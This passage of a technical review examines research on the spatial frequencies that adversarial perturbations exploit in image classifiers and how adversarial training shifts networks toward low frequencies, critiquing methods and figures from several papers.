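The most direct comparison of robust and non-robust components uses the method of Ilyas and colleagues, which alters a random starting image until a network's representation of it matches that of a target image. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the CIFAR-10 test set with a standard network and an adversarially trained one. The images made with the adversarially trained network differed from the originals mostly at low frequencies, while those made with the standard network differed mostly at middle frequencies.

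The meaning of this result depends on which original image they subtracted. The main text refers to the target, the natural image whose representation the search was trying to match, but the figure caption refers to the starting image. If they subtracted the starting image, the difference is what the search added to match the representation, and the result shows which frequencies each network responds to. If they subtracted the target, the difference is what the search could leave unmatched, which would suggest nearly the opposite.

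The result suggests that the starting image was subtracted, rather than the target. A search through a standard network usually leaves most of the starting image in place, so subtracting the target would give roughly the difference between two unrelated photographs. That difference would be mostly at low frequencies, but the plot for the standard network shows middle frequencies.

On this reading, the experiment supports a link between robust features and low frequencies, but it links non-robust features to middle frequencies, not the highest ones. The only evidence is a set of plots for one dataset, without numbers, and it is circular in the same way as Li and Li's test.

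### Measures that exaggerate the high frequencies

Wang, Yang and colleagues also attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images with four methods and measured how much each frequency changed. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT) and divided each change by the image's own coefficient:

relative change = average of | (DCT(x′) − DCT(x)) / DCT(x) |

Here x′ is the attacked image. All four attacks produced the largest relative changes at middle and high frequencies, so the researchers conclude that attackers target those frequencies.

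Much of this result comes from dividing by the image's own coefficient. In the illustrative image, a typical coefficient is 1.30 at one to two cycles and 0.16 at eight to sixteen, so a perturbation with equal strength at every frequency would produce a relative change about eight times as large in the top octave as in the lowest. The average is also unstable, because a few images with a coefficient near zero can dominate it. The attack budgets were also large, with two of the attacks able to change each pixel by up to 0.15 (about 38 of 255 steps), nearly five times the usual ℓ∞ budget.

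Their theoretical argument has a similar problem. They prove that the sum of all pixel changes is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient, and infer that low-frequency changes cost the attacker more. But the same bound holds at every frequency k. For an image written as a list of d pixels,

|X′_k − X_k| = |Σₙ (x′ₙ − xₙ) · exp(−2πikn/d)| ≤ Σₙ |x′ₙ − xₙ|

because every exponential has an absolute value of 1. The bound therefore gives an attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies.

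Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, repeatedly split each image into lower and higher frequency bands and compared the clean and attacked versions of each band. After one split, the higher band had changed more. After three, the high-frequency parts of lower bands had changed most, and the highest band ranked third. They measured change by the angle between the clean and attacked coefficients, which exaggerates changes in bands where the image is weak. The highest band ranked only third even on this measure, which suggests that these perturbations do not peak at the very top of the spectrum.

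### CIFAR-10 compared with larger photographs

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies adversarial perturbations use depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. They compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection of 64 × 64 photographs, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two.

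They first measured how strongly a network's highest class score responds to each frequency of the perturbation, averaged over the validation images. Standard networks responded most strongly to higher frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low and middle frequencies on the other two datasets. This sensitivity guides the attack but is not the spectrum of the finished perturbation. The plots use histogram equalisation, a contrast adjustment that preserves the order of the values but not their relative sizes.

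They then restricted projected gradient descent to chosen frequencies. Each step is

step = α · sign( D⁻¹( D(∇L) ⊙ M ) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, D is the DCT, α is the step size, and the mask M keeps the chosen frequencies and sets the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10, attacks on standard networks succeeded more often at higher frequencies, and adversarial training reversed this trend. On the other two datasets the trend was the same after both kinds of training.

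Maiya and colleagues point out that the sign function adds frequencies outside the band to which the perturbation is restricted. The sign of a single wave is a square wave, which has about 19% of its power at three times, five times and higher odd multiples of the original frequency. An ℓ∞ attack restricted to low frequencies therefore also contains some higher ones. When they repeated the sensitivity measurement with an ℓ2 attack, which needs no sign step, the pattern across the datasets did not change.

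To test how much the labels depend on each part of the spectrum, Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with coefficients randomly deleted from one of four frequency bands, then tested them on ordinary images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Even high deletion rates in the highest band had little effect on accuracy on the two larger datasets. CIFAR-10 networks can evidently get much of the information they need from higher frequencies, which are also where attacks on them work best.

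Image size complicates the comparison. A wave of 16 cycles per image is the highest frequency that a row of 32 pixels can hold, but it lies in the lowest seventh of the range for a row of 224 pixels. Perturbations with the same number of cycles per image could therefore be "high-frequency" on CIFAR-10 and "low-frequency" on ImageNet. To check this, Maiya and colleagues shrank the larger photographs and trained new networks, and they report similar behaviour across sizes. They also report the same trends with a second architecture, VGG-16. But both VGG-16 and their main architecture, ResNet-18, are convolutional networks with small filters, so the VGG-16 result is weak evidence about other types of network.

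### Which part of a perturbation does the damage

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a cleaner comparison because both contain 32 × 32 photographs, sorted into 10 classes in the first and 100 in the second. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared these two datasets and Tiny ImageNet, using ResNet-18 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They split the finished perturbations with low-pass and high-pass filters that kept equal numbers of frequency coefficients, then added each part separately to the clean images.

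On all three datasets, both parts lowered the accuracy of standard networks, and accuracy approached zero as the filters let more of the perturbation through. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and caused most of the damage on Tiny ImageNet. The difference between the two CIFAR datasets cannot come from image size or architecture, so it is good evidence that the dataset matters. The filters gave both parts the same number of coefficients but not the same power, so the results don't show whether one part is more harmful at equal strength.

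A second test added one wave of fixed strength at a time and recorded the error rate. Standard networks were sensitive to both low and high frequencies on the two CIFAR datasets, but mainly to low frequencies on Tiny ImageNet. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attack with full access to the network concentrates on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

They also trained networks on low-pass images that kept a quarter of the coefficients, with otherwise standard training. They attacked these networks in the same way as networks trained on full images. The table gives accuracy on unfiltered test images.

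| Dataset | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unfiltered | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unfiltered | 74.95% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Low-pass | 67.94% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Unfiltered | 60.48% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Low-pass | 55.76% | 0.0% |

Networks trained without the upper three quarters of the spectrum were as vulnerable as the other networks. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the average spectra of the perturbations show a clear square where the filter had kept frequencies, so the attacks mainly used the low frequencies that these networks had learned. Networks can therefore be vulnerable without high-frequency information, and the low frequencies of photographs must also contain non-robust features, as the earlier estimate for the illustrative image suggested.

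### Attacks confined to low frequencies

Several successful attacks use only low frequencies. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) attacked a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-frequency DCT coefficients. Their attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

| Share of each axis kept | Number of coefficients | Mean squared change | Success rate |
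|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

With one sixty-fourth of the coefficients, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large, making the perturbation about 1.6 times as long. In the smallest subspace, which contains waves of up to about three cycles per image, it succeeded on more than half of the images.

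These figures also allow a rough estimate of where the network is sensitive. Near a given image, suppose that the gap between the correct class's score and that of its closest rival is m and changes linearly, with gradient w. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap has length m/‖w‖₂. If the attacker may use only low frequencies, the length is m/‖w_low‖₂, where w_low is the low-frequency part of w. The ratio of the mean squared changes is then

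‖w‖₂² / ‖w_low‖₂² ≈ 2.5

so the lowest 1.6% of the coefficients contain about 40% of the gradient's power. By this estimate, an unrestricted attack would place most of its power outside the low band, even though the network is far more sensitive to a typical wave inside it. An average spectrum and a band-limited attack can therefore give seemingly opposite results for the same network.

Random noise gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues added noise of equal length to 1,000 images, either at all frequencies or only at low ones. The low-frequency noise fooled the network more often, and noise confined to the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis worked best. Searching only low frequencies therefore helps attackers who can see only the network's outputs and must search partly at random. It cut the queries one such attack needed by a factor of about four.

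*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequency bands to test whether the advantage comes from low frequencies or just from searching fewer dimensions. Only attacks that kept the low frequencies had an advantage, and only against defended networks. These attacks left defended ImageNet networks about as vulnerable as undefended ones. People could see the low-frequency perturbations at a budget of 16/255, so the results show that networks are vulnerable to such perturbations, but not that the perturbations are always imperceptible. Maiya and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 on the larger datasets and describe low-frequency perturbations there as imperceptible.

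### How small filters could favour high frequencies

The differences between datasets suggest that the photographs determine which frequencies an attack uses. The network's design may also contribute. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) proposes that small convolutional filters push networks towards high-frequency features. The same group extended the work to more datasets and architectures in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024).

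The argument starts with a linear network, whose score for an image x is β · x. The vector β combines the weights of all L layers. Many different vectors usually fit the training images, and the architecture influences which of them gradient descent finds. An earlier theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) covers two cases. With fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every pixel, training converges to the solution with the smallest ‖β‖₂. With convolutional filters as wide as the image, it converges to the one with the smallest

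‖β̂‖_{2/L} = ( Σ_k |β̂_k|^{2/L} )^{L/2}

where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β. For L = 2 this is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Suppose that one solution has a single coefficient of 1 and another has two coefficients of 0.6. A fully connected network ends up with the second, because its sum of squares is 0.72 instead of 1. A convolutional network ends up with the first, because its sum of absolute values is 1 instead of 1.2. Wide convolutional filters thus favour solutions with few frequencies, which may be high or low.

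Practical networks use small filters. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter that covers only a few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. A filter as wide as the image can pick out a single low frequency, but a three-pixel filter that averages neighbouring values also responds to high frequencies, with about 8% of its energy in the upper half of the frequency range.

But the principle applies equally to high frequencies. Reversing the sign of the middle pixel of this filter swaps its low and high frequencies without making it wider, so small filters cannot be confined to either end of the spectrum. They shift a network towards high frequencies only if it would otherwise concentrate on low ones, which is plausible given the spectrum of photographs.

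The argument then extends to several layers. The combined filter's spectrum is the product of the layers' spectra, frequency by frequency:

β̂ = ŵ₁ ⊙ ŵ₂ ⊙ … ⊙ ŵ_{L−1}

The proof in the 2020 version relies on the low-frequency share of β being at most the product of the layers' low-frequency shares, which isn't true in general. For example, one three-pixel averaging filter has about 8% of its energy in the upper half of the frequencies, but two in a row have only about 0.9%. Stacking small filters can therefore make the combined filter smoother, so the case for a high-frequency bias depends mainly on the experiments.

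In a linear model with two classes, the most damaging ℓ2 perturbation points along the weight vector β, so it has the same spectrum. An ℓ∞ attack uses ε · sign(β), whose spectrum is somewhat different. Ortega Caro and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the spectra of the weights and of the perturbations, using gradients in place of weights for nonlinear networks. The correlation was only 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 for nonlinear ones. They suggest that an attack can succeed using only some of the directions the network has learned.

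### Different architectures on the same images

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four types of network on CIFAR-10: fully connected, convolutional with image-wide filters, convolutional with small filters, and locally connected. A locally connected network also uses small filters but learns separate weights for each position, while a convolutional network reuses the same weights across the image. Adversarial perturbations against the convolutional networks with small filters had the most high-frequency energy, especially when the networks were deeper. Perturbations against the locally connected networks had less, so the bias toward high frequencies requires shared weights as well as small filters.

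In the 2024 paper, Caro and colleagues compared three of these types on five datasets, measuring the frequency below which half the energy of the weights and perturbations lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this frequency was higher for small convolutional filters than for image-wide ones. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) did not show this pattern, which they attribute to a lack of useful high-frequency information. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the high-frequency share of the learned weights fell as filter width increased from 3 to 32 pixels.

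In the clearest test, Caro and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class its own fixed random pattern within one frequency band and added it to all training and test images of that class. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with L = 3.

| Network | No added signal | Low-frequency signal | Middle-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 42.5% | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
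| Convolutional, image-wide filters | 40.1% | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |

All three networks used the low-frequency signal, but only the convolutional network with small filters made full use of the other two. The planted pattern closely resembles the patch model's non-robust feature because each class has a fixed vector that is added to all its images. The high-frequency pattern's ℓ2 length is roughly 0.01 at most, far below the common budget of 0.5, so an attacker could easily replace it with another class's pattern. Standard training can therefore learn such a component from photographs, depending on the architecture.

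The experiment does not show that photographs naturally contain such a component. It also does not show which frequencies a network would learn first, because the researchers scaled the signal to the photographs' power in each band, which made the low-frequency pattern 1,000 times as strong as the high-frequency one.

Ortega Caro and colleagues found further evidence in vision transformers. They trained transformers with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy of about 80%. Perturbations against all the transformers had more low-frequency energy than those against the ResNet, and larger patches shifted the energy to lower frequencies. A transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every patch, much as a convolution does. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations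 moved to still lower frequencies. On ImageNet, purely convolutional networks had the highest-frequency perturbations, transformers had lower ones, and hybrids were in between. These ready-made networks differ in many other ways, so the controlled CIFAR-10 comparisons are stronger evidence about the cause.

In the 2020 study, the architecture changed which frequencies the attacks used but did not make the networks robust. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every type of network, including the transformers.

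The spectrum of adversarial perturbations also shifts during training. When Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 repeatedly as it learned CIFAR-10, the early perturbations were relatively large and mostly low-frequency. Later ones were smaller and had more high-frequency energy. This fits the earlier finding of Wang, Wu and colleagues that networks learn to use low frequencies first. If high frequencies were the patch model's non-robust component, they should instead dominate the early perturbations.

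### Whether the component belongs to the data

A perturbation's spectrum depends on both the images and the network. Perturbations can exploit a frequency only if the data contain class information at that frequency. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have little class information at high frequencies, small filters did not have their usual effect. But the fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs had perturbations with different spectra. High-frequency perturbations against a ResNet therefore show that this type of network is sensitive to high frequencies, but not that all the non-robust information in the photographs is at those frequencies. The 2024 paper's statement that the bias exists "independently of the training dataset" goes further than its own results, as does the conclusion of Maiya and colleagues that the dataset alone explains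 the pattern.

This means that experimenters cannot locate the data's non-robust component by attacking a single architecture. It does not contradict the patch model, whose theorems cover only one kind of convolutional network. The spectra also fit Allen-Zhu and Li's account, in which dense mixtures form in the network's weights. If small filters give these mixtures more high-frequency energy, the perturbations will have more of it too, even though no image contains a separate high-frequency component that an attacker could replace.

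Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, examined the link between the frequencies a network needs to classify an image and those an attack uses. For each image they learned two masks, each of which multiplies every Fourier coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, with a penalty that pushes the numbers towards 0. One mask kept just enough of the clean image for the network to classify it correctly, and the other kept just enough of the attacked image for the network to still make the same mistake.

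The two sets of masks were related. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a standard linear measure of correlation gave 0.25 to 0.30 across three attacks. A nonlinear measure, which tests whether describing the two sets together takes fewer variables than describing them separately, gave 0.60 to 0.66. On ten ImageNet classes, the nonlinear values were 0.62 to 0.63 for a ResNet-18 and 0.56 to 0.59 for a vision transformer.

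Basile and colleagues, who published the final version in 2025, describe this as a strong correlation between a network's bias and the attack. Some correlation is expected, because both masks come from the same network and from two nearly identical versions of one picture. The similar values for the ResNet and the transformer suggest that attacks use frequencies related to those the network relies on, whether or not it is convolutional. The masks do not show whether this reliance comes from the network's architecture or from the photographs.

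## How adversarial training changes the frequencies a network uses

The patch model also predicts that, during adversarial training, a network will stop learning the non-robust component and rely on the robust one. This prediction does not depend on the spectra of perturbations. If the non-robust component consists of high frequencies, adversarially trained networks should ignore those frequencies and still classify images by the low ones.

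### Noise, fog and single waves

In 2019, Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding one wave at a time to the test images and recording the error rate:

X̃ = X + r · v · U

Here U is a striped wave with norm one, v is its strength and r is a random sign. Repeating the test for every wave gives a map of the frequencies that disturb the network. With v = 4, the standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to the higher frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. On images with random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, in a square three coefficients wide, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

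These waves have an ℓ2 norm of 4, eight times the usual budget of 0.5, and are not optimised against the network. The maps therefore measure its response to strong, fixed patterns, which may differ from its response to a small attack.

Yin and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Relative to photographs, noise and blur change mostly high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast change mostly low ones. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels and includes a third network, whose inputs first pass through a low-pass filter of width 15.

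| Damage | Standard training | Adversarial training | Standard training, low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | 87.25% | 92.35% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 74.47% |
| Impulse noise | 54.28% | 68.81% | 59.99% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | 87.70% |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | 89.96% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 69.17% |
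| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 81.91% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on both kinds of noise and by 23 points on glass blur, although it lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points. These gains fit the prediction well, but the losses at low frequencies fit it less well. Relative to each network's accuracy on clean images, fog lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 14.6 points and the standard network's by 6.3. Reduced contrast, however, lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10.3 points and the standard network's by 14.0, and a change of brightness had almost no effect on the adversarially trained network. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result by Ford and colleagues (2019), in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%, so the size of this effect evidently varies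 between networks or levels of severity.

Contrast tests are also hard to interpret in terms of frequency, because reducing contrast shrinks every wave in the picture by the same factor. The change is mostly low-frequency only because the photograph itself is mostly low-frequency. A network that has learned to ignore weak signals might fail on a low-contrast picture whatever frequencies it uses.

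A further experiment suggests that frequency alone does not predict these losses. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as fog, but a different pattern. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, yet its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%.

In this study, Yin and colleagues used adversarial training only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they trained with random noise instead, which raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.92% to 69.56% and lowered accuracy on foggy images from 57.15% to 47.36%. This pattern is similar to the one on CIFAR-10, so adversarial training would plausibly have the same effect on ImageNet, although random noise is not an adversarial attack.

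### Smoother filters in the first layer

Wang and colleagues looked for the same change in the networks' weights. Convolving an image with a filter multiplies the image's spectrum by the filter's spectrum, so a smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar, weakens high frequencies. They plotted the first-layer filters of two CIFAR-10 networks, and those of the adversarially trained network looked smoother. They judged this by eye, from filters only three pixels wide. They report that the difference is clearer in another architecture with five-pixel filters. The argument applies only to the first layer, since later layers do not process the image directly.

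They then smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network without any further training. Each weight w at position (i, j) received a share ρ of its eight neighbours:

w(i, j) ← w(i, j) + ρ · Σ w(neighbours)

Smoothing the standard network's filters with ρ = 1 raised its accuracy under projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%. The adversarially trained network scored 40.3% under the same attack, and smoothing its filters lowered that to 33.7%. At a budget of 0.09, the smoothed standard network scored 7.8% and the adversarially trained network 3.8%, both below the 10% expected from guessing. Smooth filters thus accompany adversarial robustness but produce little of it. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that networks with smooth filters are not always robust.

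In their accuracy curves, the adversarially trained network hardly responded to high-frequency components at a radius of 12 or 16, but at a radius of 4 it responded to the high-frequency component more than the standard network did. The component at radius 4 still includes the middle frequencies, so the network may have kept those as well as the low frequencies and dropped only the highest.

### Accuracy on low-pass images

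Huang and colleagues measured how much of the frequency spectrum a network needs by testing standard, low-pass-trained and adversarially trained networks on images filtered to different degrees. The first two kinds are the networks described in the previous section.

| Dataset | Training | Lowest 1/16 of coefficients | Lowest 1/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 17.93% | 46.71% | 94.43% |
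| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass images | 45.29% | 91.45% | 92.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 57.82% | 78.63% | 81.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 7.52% | 45.46% | 74.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Low-pass images | 22.29% | 68.92% | 67.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 33.94% | 50.27% | 54.18% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 2.98% | 18.42% | 60.48% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Low-pass images | 4.97% | 56.80% | 55.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 14.99% | 32.18% | 46.64% |

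On CIFAR-10, deleting three quarters of the coefficients lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about three points, while the standard network lost more than half its accuracy. CIFAR-100 gave a similar result. On Tiny ImageNet, the adversarially trained network lost nearly a third of its accuracy, so it still used a good deal of high-frequency information. In all three datasets, adversarially trained networks were also the most accurate on the most heavily filtered images. Adversarial perturbations against these networks also shifted towards low frequencies, which fits Yin and colleagues' finding that attacks on their adversarially trained network had a spectrum like that of photographs.

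Adversarially trained networks make little use of high frequencies, but this can explain only about a fifth to a third of their loss in clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to these missing frequencies because, on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy of 81.98% is close to the 80.58% that the standard network reaches on images filtered to a width of 20. Their own low-pass networks are a better comparison, because they were trained without the upper three quarters of the spectrum. On CIFAR-10 the low-pass network lost only 2.4 points, compared with 12.5 for the adversarially trained network. The losses were 7.0 and 20.8 points on CIFAR-100, and 4.7 and 13.8 on Tiny ImageNet. Some of the remaining loss may reflect how hard adversarial training is, but much of it probably arises because the adversarially trained network also stops using some useful low-frequency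 information.

Testing whether a network can classify images from their high frequencies alone is a more direct measure of how it uses them than a low-pass test, which removes them. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, ran this test on 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They removed the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the frequencies along each axis and divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its clean accuracy. The adversarially trained networks scored close to zero, as the patch model predicts for a suppressed component.

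However, there was little high-frequency use for adversarial training to suppress, since even the network that used high frequencies most classified only 9% of the high-pass images correctly on average. The networks that Yin and colleagues trained on high-pass ImageNet images exceeded 50% accuracy, so the photographs contain far more high-frequency information than a network trained on full photographs can use when the low frequencies are removed. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that the most robust networks all had almost no accuracy on high-pass images, but networks with such low accuracy varied widely in adversarial robustness.

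### Whether training moves reliance from high to low

Maiya and colleagues dispute the claim that adversarial training shifts a network's attention from high to low frequencies. They found this shift on CIFAR-10, but standard networks already responded more to lower frequencies on the two larger datasets, and adversarial training only concentrated that response further.

One of their tests repeats a measure that Wang, Yang and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. It deletes a single frequency f from an image and records how much the network's score for a class c changes:

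O_f(x) = | h_c(x) − h_c(x without f) |

On CIFAR-10, the scores were larger at high frequencies before adversarial training and at low frequencies after it, as the earlier study had reported. On the two larger datasets, the scores were already larger at low frequencies, and adversarial training changed them across the whole spectrum. This is hard to reconcile with a non-robust component that occupies only the high frequencies.

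Maiya and colleagues then tested cause and effect more directly by changing the attack used in training. Networks trained against perturbations in a single frequency band withstood attacks in that band, even when it was the lowest. This result agrees with Yin and colleagues' findings, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on fog-like noise made the network more robust to low-frequency waves and failed to help only against fog itself.

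Training against middle or high frequencies protected networks from a fairly broad range of attacks, while training against low frequencies protected them from a narrower one. In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues divided the training attack between the two halves of the spectrum:

δ = λ · α · sign(∇L_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(∇L_high)

One gradient contains only low frequencies and the other only high frequencies. α is the step size, and a larger λ puts more of the attack into low frequencies. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ generally increased robustness and reduced clean accuracy, although robustness on ImageNet fell steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped sharply.

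Adversarial training evidently has to suppress whichever frequencies an attacker can exploit, and these differ between datasets. The larger photographs needed a training attack that included low frequencies, and CIFAR-10 needed one that included high frequencies. The drop on ImageNet suggests that the middle frequencies matter there too. The non-robust component therefore does not seem to be purely high-frequency, since a training attack on high frequencies should then have been enough on every dataset.

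### The band of frequencies used for recognition

Psychologists measure which frequencies people use by adding noise to a picture, one frequency band at a time. If noise in a band makes an object unrecognisable, the person was relying on that band. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues applied this method to 14 people and 76 networks in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), using ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes.

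The researchers converted the images to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 20% and added noise in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to these thresholds and used the curve's width at half its height to measure the width of the frequency band used for recognition.

For people, the fitted band was one octave wide and centred on about 40 cycles per image, though fitting each person separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves. The networks' bands were between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide, so noise at frequencies above and below the human band disturbed networks but not people. Stronger adversarial training widened the networks' band further. Among the adversarially trained networks, the position, width and height of the curve together explained 66% of the variation in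 robustness.

This result seems to contradict the others, since a network that ignores high frequencies should have a narrower band. The 50% threshold probably explains the discrepancy. A network that classifies 90% of the noise-free, low-contrast pictures correctly must lose 40 points to reach the threshold, while one that starts at 55% must lose only five. A network that starts with low accuracy therefore looks sensitive to noise in every band. The fitted curve has no term for a general increase in sensitivity, so it widens instead.

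Gavrikov and Keuper criticise the measure because adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images. Subramanian and colleagues could not measure some networks because they failed to reach 50% accuracy even without noise, and they list the three with the strongest adversarial training among these. Yet they also report a band for one of the three, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, and at 5.98 octaves it is the widest they report.

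The correlation between bandwidth and robustness also depended on the strength of the attack. Subramanian and colleagues measured robustness with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. When they repeated the test with the more common budget of 4/255, the correlation among adversarially trained networks was no longer significant. They think this is because even mild adversarial training was enough to resist the weaker attack, so the networks' robustness hardly differed.

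Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network's accuracy under noise by its accuracy without noise, to correct for a low starting accuracy. They also used all 1,000 classes and all 50,000 validation images for each condition, compared with about 30 images in the original study. With these changes, they describe adversarially trained networks as clustering at the narrow end of the range of bandwidths, the opposite of the original finding. But they give conflicting accounts of whether a narrow band goes with more or less adversarial robustness, and their results did not correlate with those from the 16-class test. This method has not yet established which frequencies adversarially trained networks use.

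### Training networks to rely on chosen frequencies

The experiments so far start with adversarial training and look for a change in frequency use. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, reversed the order. They made networks rely on chosen frequencies, without any attacks in training, and then measured robustness. Their loss adds two penalties to the usual one:

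loss = L(x, y) + λ₁ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖² + λ₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x_high)‖²

f(x) is the list of class scores, and x_low and x_high are filtered versions of the image. The first penalty pushes the network toward the same output when high frequencies are removed, and the second does the same for low frequencies. The table gives the best accuracy across the tested cutoffs under projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Small ImageNet is a custom set of 224 × 224 photographs in ten broad classes.

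| Dataset | One penalty | Both penalties | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% | 55% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% | Not reported |

The low-frequency penalty produced substantial robustness only on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Robustness there depended on the cutoff. It was 41% when the filter kept the lowest 14% of the coefficients and 0% when it kept the lowest 39%. On CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, neither penalty helped by itself at any cutoff.

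Standard networks on SVHN were already insensitive to high-frequency noise, and most of the information that distinguishes the digits is at low frequencies. The penalty therefore worked where networks relied least on high frequencies. If high frequencies were the main source of vulnerability, the penalty should have helped most on CIFAR-10, where standard networks are sensitive to them.

The result on Small ImageNet is even harder to explain in those terms. The most robust network there was penalized for giving inconsistent answers on low-pass and high-pass versions of each image. The high-pass filter removed only the lowest 3% of the coefficients, so the images kept many middle frequencies, but the penalty still encouraged the network to use information above the lowest band. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that penalties covering a wide range of frequencies work better when the useful information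 is spread widely. Another possibility is that any penalty for changing the answer makes a network somewhat less sensitive in general.

Combining the penalties with adversarial training raised robust accuracy on SVHN from 54% to 66% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency penalty raised robust accuracy from 55% to 60% with no loss of clean accuracy, although the same penalty had not helped without adversarial training.

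Bernhard and colleagues conclude from a separate experiment that low-frequency features are mostly robust. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on low-pass images and found that perturbations made for a standard network fooled these networks less often as the filter removed more high frequencies. But the perturbations may have failed more often because they changed features that the low-pass networks do not use.

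### Why removing a band is the stronger test

Adversarial training would weaken a network's response to high frequencies whether photographs contained non-robust features only at those frequencies or at every frequency. In the illustrative image of the earlier sections, all but the broadest waves are weak relative to the attacker's budget. A network that learns to ignore everything an attacker can easily overwrite will therefore keep some of the broadest waves, but drop many of the intermediate ones and nearly all the fine ones.

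Adversarial training also alters the network's sensitivity at most frequencies, its response to low contrast and its use of shape. Any of these changes could produce the robustness, and the neglect of high frequencies could be a side effect.

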